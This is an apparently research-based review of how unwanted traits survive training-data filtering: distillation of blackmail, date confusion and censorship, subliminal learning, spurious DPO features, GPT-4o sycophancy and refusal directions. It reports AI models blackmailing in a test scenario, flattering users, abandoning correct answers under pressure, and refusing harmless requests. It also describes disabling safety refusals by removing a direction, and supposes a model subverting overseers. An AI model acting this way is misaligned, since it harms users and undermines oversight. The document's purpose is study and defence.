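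Even the 86% figure applies only to datasets tested alone. For a mixture, an auditor would also have to look for anything that sets one part of the data apart from similar examples, such as a user name, a template or a system prompt, and test the trained model with it present. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, though they haven't tested whether this works. They are particularly concerned about training one model on the answers of several specialised models. If the model that supplied the legal answers had a hidden fault and the others' answers were clean, the new model could learn to show the fault only on legal questions, and a test without legal questions would miss it.

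## Traits that survive the filtering of instruction data

Developers who find a bad behaviour in a finished model often delete the training examples that show it and train again, but this works surprisingly poorly. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda investigated why, using Gemini models.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gives good reason to look at instruction data. The team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared them with the released models. The scores were very similar on tests of refusal, cheating and difficult ethical choices, so later stages such as reinforcement learning had changed little. The team doesn't claim that this is true of other companies' models.

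The answers in instruction data often come from another model. Training a student model on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation, and researchers call a trait hereditary if it passes from teacher to student.

### Three traits and seven explanations

Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: negative emotion, date confusion and blackmail. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, they asked it to summarise 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. They tested for blackmail with a contrived scenario in which a model handling a company's email finds evidence of an affair and can use it as leverage.

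They considered seven reasons why such traits might survive filtering.

| Explanation | Why filtering would fail |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the model generalises from them |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers pass on the trait even when their content is unrelated to it |
| Persona from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts traits it associated with Gemini during pretraining |
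| Persona from post-training | The remaining answers still fit an assistant that has the trait |
| Missing guidance | No example covers the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts lead to the trait, whoever answers them |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any instruction data would bring out the trait |

### Changing who writes the answers

To narrow these down, the researchers compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, which showed none of the three traits after supervised fine-tuning. (Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail, probably because it wasn't capable enough.) They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's instruction data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another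 set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. The student and the prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. This largely rules out bad prompts, missing guidance and anything fixed in pretraining as causes of these two traits. Students' scores were also loosely correlated with their teachers' scores. Students were less confused about the date than their teachers, but more prone to blackmail.

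Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, while changing which model generated the answers had little effect. After training on the same data, Flash still showed more negative emotion than Olmo, so pretraining probably plays some part. If Flash had only learned to behave like Gemini, we would expect all three traits to rise and fall together.

The researchers then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and doing the reverse prevented it. Changing the answers to 540 prompts that involved roleplay had the same effects on blackmail. But when the researchers deleted either group and kept Gemini's answers to everything else, the corresponding trait barely changed.

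After the deletion, almost none of the remaining answers should have mentioned a date, yet the model's answers still expressed doubt about the year. Gemini's answers to other prompts must therefore have contained something that causes date confusion, but Engels and Nanda don't know what it was. One candidate was suspicion of a simulation, which appeared in one or both answers to 2,327 prompts. Changing the answers to those prompts affected date confusion no more than Engels and Nanda would have expected from the number of answers changed.

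Deleting the date prompts leaves the model without any examples of how to treat a date, so it relies on whatever it has picked up from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers give it examples of the right behaviour, much as modern bird names changed what a model learned from old ones. The success of the swap therefore doesn't show that Gemini's answers about dates were the only source of the trait, because if they had been, deleting them would have worked too.

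Blackmail seems to transfer more easily than date confusion. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose in proportion to Gemini's share, but a smaller share was enough to increase blackmail. Even using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to engage fully in roleplay. If they are right, a filter for blackmail would miss the relevant examples, because they contain roleplay but no blackmail.

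### The same pattern in open models

The Gemini study reports its main results as charts from a private training pipeline. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated parts of the study with models that anyone can download. In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from another family. Conmy trained the student on Gemma's answers to 20,000 Olmo prompts, 844 of which appeared to involve roleplay.

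| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with the roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

The result was more extreme for political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. After training on Qwen's answers to the same general prompts, Llama-3.2-3B denied about 35% of such facts, up from 1%. A filter for content about China could hardly help, because it flagged only four of the 20,000 answers. Adding 660 questions about China to the data lowered the rate to about 5% when the answers were honest ones from another model, but raised it to 48% when they were Qwen's. Conmy mentions later work suggesting that general political content in the data may be responsible.

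Conmy also passed negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model, after removing every answer in which a judge found any trace of it. This differs from the Gemini result, where the teacher made little difference, perhaps because Conmy chose a teacher known for its despair. The effect was small, averaging 0.68 out of 10, and removing about twice as many answers by combining several judges lowered it only to 0.63. Conmy also removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The Qwen student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative, so it wasn't imitating what it had read about Gemma in pretraining.

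Traits don't always pass to the student. Gemma's blackmail did not transfer to the same Qwen base model. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on the outputs of the heavily censored DeepSeek V4 Flash. The students got better at financial reasoning and were no more censored than before. This result might differ from Conmy's because the training was aimed at finance, whereas Conmy used general instructions.

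A trait can transfer through training data that contains no rule violations, so a reviewer checking for violations would not catch it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for choosing them. Its students learned to rationalise breaking a rule that required the safe option, even when they had trained only on dilemmas where either option was allowed.

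### Habits that come with the assistant

Filtering can also fail because the model acquired the behaviour before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They looked at seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to rank the examples by likely influence, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

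For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping all bold formatting from the training data also did not make the model use bold in fewer answers.

The ranking methods had some use. When Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that a judge model ranked as most harmful reduced this to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.9%.

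Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the seven behaviours, including the liberal answers. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned these behaviours during midtraining as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings that persona out. Refusal was the clear exception, as it did not increase after training on code alone, and targeted filtering reduced it.

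This explanation fits Gemini's date confusion and blackmail less well. If any instruction data could bring out these traits, Olmo's answers should have done so too.

### Subliminal learning

In the extreme case, the teacher's answers have no meaningful connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025, in work that later appeared in *Nature*, and named it subliminal learning. In one example, a preference for owls passed through number sequences. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* explains that the researchers had filtered out anything that broke the number format or referred to the trait.

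*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. The student can learn more than a single word. For example, one that had picked up a preference for cats replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

A short calculation shows why the teacher and student generally need the same initialisation, or starting weights. Suppose that both models start from weights θ₀, and that training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the student takes one gradient step towards matching that output, using squared error, its weights change by

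Δθ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

δ·Δθ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the output. This holds for any x, including a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Their result applies only to small steps and doesn't show how much of a trait a real student will learn.

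It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that favours owls only because of its prompt, since the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation. In two open models, the prompt had nearly the same effect as adding a single direction to the teacher's activations, and the student learned a similar direction during fine-tuning.

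Small effects of this kind are easy to overstate. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers may mistake ordinary drift from fine-tuning for transfer, and may be tempted to focus on the traits that happened to transfer.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Conmy's teachers and students also came from different model families. Ordinary answers have far more content than number lists, so any student could learn a teacher's tone, assumptions and willingness to role-play from them.

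### Tracing a trait to documents

If a few documents are responsible for most of a trait, a developer could replace only those. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for such documents using an artificial dataset called Phantom Transfer. A teacher model that had been told to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom answered ordinary prompts. A filter then removed open references to the subject. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, there were 4,000 such answers, each paired with a clean version for comparison.

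The researchers replaced 1% of the affected answers with their clean versions and measured how often the student mentioned the subject. They compared several ways of choosing that 1%, including MAGIC and SwapMagic. MAGIC is an existing method for estimating how each example affects the trained model, and SwapMagic is their new version for replacements.

| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate after training |
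|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Judge model | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing about 40 well-chosen answers therefore halved the mention rate. In the reverse test, the researchers replaced half of a clean dataset with affected answers. The mention rate was 66% when they chose the answers with SwapMagic and 0% when they chose them at random. The trait's influence was evidently concentrated in some of the answers, though a judge reading them could not reliably tell which.

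Another of their methods, GradDiff, identified themes in the data without knowing the subject in advance. According to Barlark, it found British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These are ordinary features that go with the four subjects, so the signal may be less mysterious than it appears. Conmy had already suggested that the dataset's filters might miss associations such as London with rain.

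The researchers warn that Phantom Transfer is "unrealistically favourable", because it is unusually easy to estimate how a change to the data will affect training. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, so the two shared their starting weights, unlike the models in the Gemini study. The methods were slow and expensive, and preliminary tests in more realistic settings gave negative results.

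## Features that travel together in preference data

A preference pair shows a model which of two answers is better, but not why. If the better answers in a dataset are more accurate and also tend to be longer, more polite or more agreeable, the model can learn any of these features. Researchers call a feature core if it causes the preference, and spurious if it only tends to accompany the preferred answer.

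### How one comparison changes a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. It measures how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from those in a frozen copy of the model, made before this training. The mathematics is simplest for a log-linear model, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x, y)),

where φ lists the answer's features and θ gives each feature a weight. Let w be the change in the weights since training began, and let Δφ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss on one pair is

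L = −log σ(β w·Δφ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which is

−∇L = β(1 − σ(β w·Δφ)) Δφ.

Training starts with w = 0, and σ(0) = ½, so the first step is proportional to β/2 times the average Δφ. The model therefore begins to learn every feature that differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, as *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) points out.

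Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and the better answer is always the accurate one. Accuracy is the core feature, with a difference of +1 in every pair. Bullet points are a spurious feature, found only in the better answer in 80 pairs (+1) and only in the other answer in 20 (−1). The average differences are 1 and 0.6, so the first gradient step is 0.5β on accuracy and 0.3β on bullet points. The model first gives bullet points three-fifths as much weight as accuracy, although accuracy alone explains every choice.

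### What longer training does

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same arrangement of data for ordinary classifiers. Their results apply to log-linear DPO because it is a logistic regression on feature differences. The 80 easy pairs soon contribute little to the gradient. The 20 pairs in which bullet points favour the worse answer contribute for longer, and their gradients act to lower the spurious weight. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls towards zero, but only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio starts at 0.6 and is still 0.34 after 100 steps, 0.16 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 10,000.

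The ratio falls because the core weight keeps growing, not because the spurious weight disappears. Late in training, the two groups of pairs push on the spurious weight s about equally hard in opposite directions, so with a core weight of c,

80 e^(−β(c + s)) ≈ 20 e^(−β(c − s)).

This gives s ≈ (ln 2)/β. If two answers are equally accurate and only one has bullet points, training multiplies the odds of the bulleted answer by 2^(1/β), or about 1,000 at the common setting β = 0.1. Real models have many more features and rarely train for this long, but a preference that doesn't affect accuracy scores can still greatly change what the model writes.

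The ratio may not fall at all if some labels are wrong. Suppose accuracy favours the chosen answer in only 90 pairs, and bullet points independently favour it in 80. The best-fitting weights are then (ln 9)/β for accuracy and (ln 4)/β for bullet points, a ratio of 0.63. More training or more pairs of the same kind would not lower it.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which a model comes to rely on a spurious feature either because the feature differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or because it is correlated with a core feature. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove either cause. Their formula assumes that the model's preferences are still weak, which limits its use for long training. In the example without labelling mistakes, it wrongly gives the bullet points a final weight of zero.

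### Ties between equally good answers

A developer can weaken a spurious feature by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that feature. The winner of each tie is random. At the start of training, the ties cancel out and have no effect on average. Once the model has come to favour bullet points, they pull the spurious weight back with an average force of

(β/2) tanh(βs/2),

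and they leave the weight on accuracy alone. Like the modern bird names in the earlier experiments, ties help by separating two features that the rest of the data confounds.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly in 92% of pairs like those in its training data, but in only 64% of pairs where the spurious correlations were reversed. Training with ties raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to 87% and left accuracy on the others unchanged.

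*Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, examined which ties to use. A model learns nothing from a tie if it already rates both answers equally, so the researchers first trained a model without ties and measured how strongly it favoured one answer in each candidate tie. They kept the ties where that preference was strongest and trained a new model on the original pairs plus these ties.

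The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two tasks. In the hotel task, quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always better, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test.

| Accuracy with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
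|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones, as did 500 selected ties on emojis. Estimating each tie's effect from the model's gradients took more computation and worked no better than the simple gap.

In both tasks, the researchers knew which features were spurious, so they could make ties by swapping the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis. It would be much harder to write two equally honest answers that differ only in how honest they look. Adding ties can also make models worse, however. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to plain DPO reduced performance in translation and summarisation, although versions of DPO designed to handle ties avoided the problem.

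Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, set out to teach a model new facts by pairing a reference answer (chosen) with the model's own answer (rejected). About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so ordinary DPO was training the model away from correct answers. They reversed the labels on those pairs and weighted them so that their style signal cancelled that of the other pairs. For example, with two pairs that differ in fact and three that differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of ⅔, and 2 − 3 × ⅔ = 0. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version improved the model's accuracy.

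### Answers from a single pair of models

Developers often have language models write both answers in a preference pair. In one method, a large model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so nobody has to judge which is better. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing then helps to predict which answer was chosen.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out by how much. If the large model's answers show a feature with probability p and the small model's with probability q, someone who saw only that feature could pick the chosen answer with an accuracy of

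½ + ½|p − q|.

If the large model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the accuracy is 80%. The average difference is 0.6, as in the worked example. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this difference, because the same two models answer all of them.

To test the method, Curci and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which many models wrote the answers and another model judged them, and made new versions in which a single pair of models wrote all the answers. They trained six small chat models on the original data, and all six improved their average score on seven benchmarks. When trained on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the others stayed level or improved much less. For OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

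The single-pair data was nevertheless easier for the models to learn. They favoured the chosen answer about 27% more often than models trained on the original data, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts. Length was an obvious one, since Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for the chosen answers in the original data. Some OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length, but formatting could still distinguish the answers. On school mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash signs separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

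These comparisons don't establish that the shortcuts caused the poor results, because the original data also used a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore built another dataset without a judge, using nine models that they ranked by benchmark scores. It gave better average results than single pairs for three of the four models they trained. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. But the gains remained well below those from the judged data, so using a wider range of models to write the responses solved only part of the problem.

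### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that had a similar problem. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The model's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings carry information about quality, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had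 kept sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights of the reward signals can be enough to increase flattery, even if each signal scores every answer as before. Suppose flattering answers average 0.1 lower than other answers on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the signals have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined score of flattering answers is 0.06 lower. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.02 higher, so training makes flattery more common.

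OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. According to the first announcement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

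This makes user approval a plausible cause, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that varied the ratings alone. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and the company thinks each change may have contributed.

### Goblins from the "Nerdy" personality

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

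OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Its prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI had used a dedicated reward to train models to follow it. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

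OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as the creature words became more common with that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training had raised the log-odds of those words by about the same amount regardless of the prompt. A distinctive prompt had confined the 19th-century persona to questions from Michael, but those models had also been trained on many contrasting answers to other users. OpenAI doesn't describe any training examples that discouraged mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations.

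The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as instruction data. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the instruction data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

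### From a misleading cue to wider misbehaviour

A model that picks hotels by the age of the building makes its mistakes at the task it learned. A spurious feature can lead to emergent misalignment only if it also affects the model's behaviour on other tasks, and the hotel and emoji experiments didn't test for that. GPT-4o's flattery may not be emergent misalignment either, because it appeared in ordinary conversations, which are what users rate.

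The goblins spread from one kind of prompt to another, but they only affected style. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a more worrying change in Olmo 3 7B. They asked the model multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

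Its preference data contained almost nothing like these conversations. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. None of those 11 showed the model abandoning a right answer to please the user. As rated by a judge model, chosen answers also agreed with the user's views no more often than rejected ones.

The result depended on which models had written the answers. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers'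 rates (on a log scale) explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

The DPO loss suggests why. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log p_chosen(y) − log p_rejected(y),

where the two terms are the probabilities that each model gives to the answer. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, without this contrast, produced less than half of the increase. The student and its teachers came from different model families, so the shared starting weights behind subliminal learning can't be the reason.

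The formula applies only to the training prompts, and it doesn't explain why the student generalised to challenges from users. The student may have learned to be more obedient rather than more sycophantic, because in several of the challenges users told the model to correct itself, and a larger model is usually better at following instructions.

Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the change in the model's internal states, but removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce the behaviour. Changing the writers did, because the signal seemed to be spread over the whole dataset, as with Gemini's hereditary traits.

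In some models, most of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

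The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to abandon right answers under pressure, though the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% on their harder test. Both studies found that the official DPO stage made Tülu 3, another open model, slightly less likely to do so. Many models had written Tülu's preference data. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with ones from the Qwen3 pair, DPO more than doubled the rate at which Tülu abandoned right answers. Yang and colleagues add that other companies' models wrote much of the supervised data, and that those models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy in the supervised data may therefore have come from preference training.

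None of this shows that a spurious preference can make a model broadly malicious. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did find one latent that could increase both misaligned answers and undue agreement with users, which is some evidence from inside the model of a connection. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research on ties, describes another possible route, in which a model learns to value looking successful because it usually looks most successful during training when it behaves well. That would make little difference until the model was capable enough to look successful by subverting its overseers. In a reply under the post, the researchers concede that ties can't remove a preference for answers that look good even on careful inspection, if careful inspection is the only way to tell which answers are equally good.

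## How refusal becomes one broad concept

Developers teach a chat model to refuse by training it on examples that each pair a particular request with a refusal. No example states a general rule, but the trained model also refuses requests it has never seen. Like preference pairs, the examples don't specify which features of a request should lead to a refusal. The model can learn a rule that is too broad and refuse harmless requests, or one that is too narrow and refuse only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

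### One direction for refusal

The idea that refusal is a single thing inside a model comes largely from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the model's internal states at the tokens between the request and the answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then used separate requests to choose the candidate that had the strongest effect on refusal and disturbed other behaviour least.

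Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, often for invented reasons. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list some verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and most of the models scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. After the removal, Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal when asked, so the direction does more than control the usual wording of refusals.

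These results show that refusals of many kinds of harmful request share something inside the model. They can't show that all refusal works through one mechanism, because averaging over a mixed set of harmful requests gives a single direction however many mechanisms are involved. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The yoga answer fits that reading, since a model that represented yoga as dangerous would refuse on those grounds.

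Later work suggests that recognising harm and declining to help are partly separate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and Sun split the refusal direction into one part that detects harm and another that carries out the refusal. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which safety instructions moved a model's states towards refusal without separating harmful and harmless requests any more sharply. A partial separation between recognising harm and refusing would help explain how GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, could volunteer harmful advice and still refuse harmful requests.

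### What base models already have

Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or uses an existing one. They took the direction from each of four chat models and compared it with the internal states of the matching base model. The base models' states were much closer to the direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones, as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety training connects it to refusal.

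Du and colleagues' finding that post-training changed the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B seems to contradict this. The base model's direction had little effect on Meta's Instruct version. But adding it to the base model raised refusal of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, and adding it to a version with only supervised fine-tuning raised refusal to 85%. The base model also refused 21% of harmful requests without any direction added.

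Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat model's refusal direction in the base model, while Du and colleagues tried to use the base model's direction in the chat models. Other researchers have found that adding a chat model's refusal direction can make a base model refuse. A base model could contain the feature that a chat model uses for refusal, even if that feature isn't the main difference between the base model's states on harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the difference between the two directions may also come from the method, since the most effective layer and token position can differ between models.

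So pretraining seems to supply a representation of harm and some tendency to refuse, while post-training makes refusal much more common and changes the direction that best controls it. We can't tell from the evidence which stage of post-training makes the change, because the supervised version that Du and colleagues tested came from a different project and isn't an intermediate stage of Meta's Instruct model.

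### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions that are too vague to answer, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts covering these cases, several kinds of safety refusal, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They extracted a direction for each set from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

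In Gemma, the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, while refusals based on missing information or abilities formed another.

But adding the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, because no direction increased refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but weaker steering produced a similar trade-off. The direction for incomplete questions was a partial exception,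 since it hardly changed Qwen's refusal rates.

The choice of direction changed how the models refused. The direction for questions that treat the model as human led to answers about not being human, and the one for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety prompts led to moral judgements or warnings about the law.

Joad and colleagues proposed an explanation for this pattern using sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they found the latents that were active more often before correct refusals than before correct answers. A small core of these latents appeared across many kinds of refusal. A longer list appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles, such as "I don't understand" or a legal disclaimer. On this account, every refusal direction makes the model refuse by strengthening the shared core, and the specialised latents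 supply the wording.

The removal experiments also suggest that refusal has more than one component. Without the safety direction, the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were unanswerable for reasons other than safety.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence of a shared core, however, because most of the directions subtracted the same average over harmless prompts. Suppose that the average states for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts lie equally far from a common centre, along perpendicular directions *a*, *b* and *c*. The similarity between the two refusal directions is then

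(a − c)·(b − c) / (‖a − c‖ ‖b − c‖) = ‖c‖² / 2‖c‖² = 0.5.

A typical score of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore occur even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. A better comparison would use separate harmless controls for each kind of refusal.

### Not knowing and not being willing

For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and another for the private number of a real person, which it shouldn't give. Each had a control, worded almost the same way, that the model could properly answer. The final 213 sets covered 20 topics, and all six models in the study refused the first two kinds of prompt and answered the controls.

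Three of the models were ordinary chat models. The researchers made the others by training these three on both kinds of refusal, using the same protocol for each model, to reduce the effect of differences in the original developers' training.

They found a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the model's internal states on the controls from its states on the matching refusal prompts. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The direction halfway between two unit vectors with similarity s accounts for (1 + s)/2 of the squared length of each, so the two refusal directions share about 85–90% of their squared length. The similarity was slightly lower after the joint training than before it in all three model families, so that training did not create the link.

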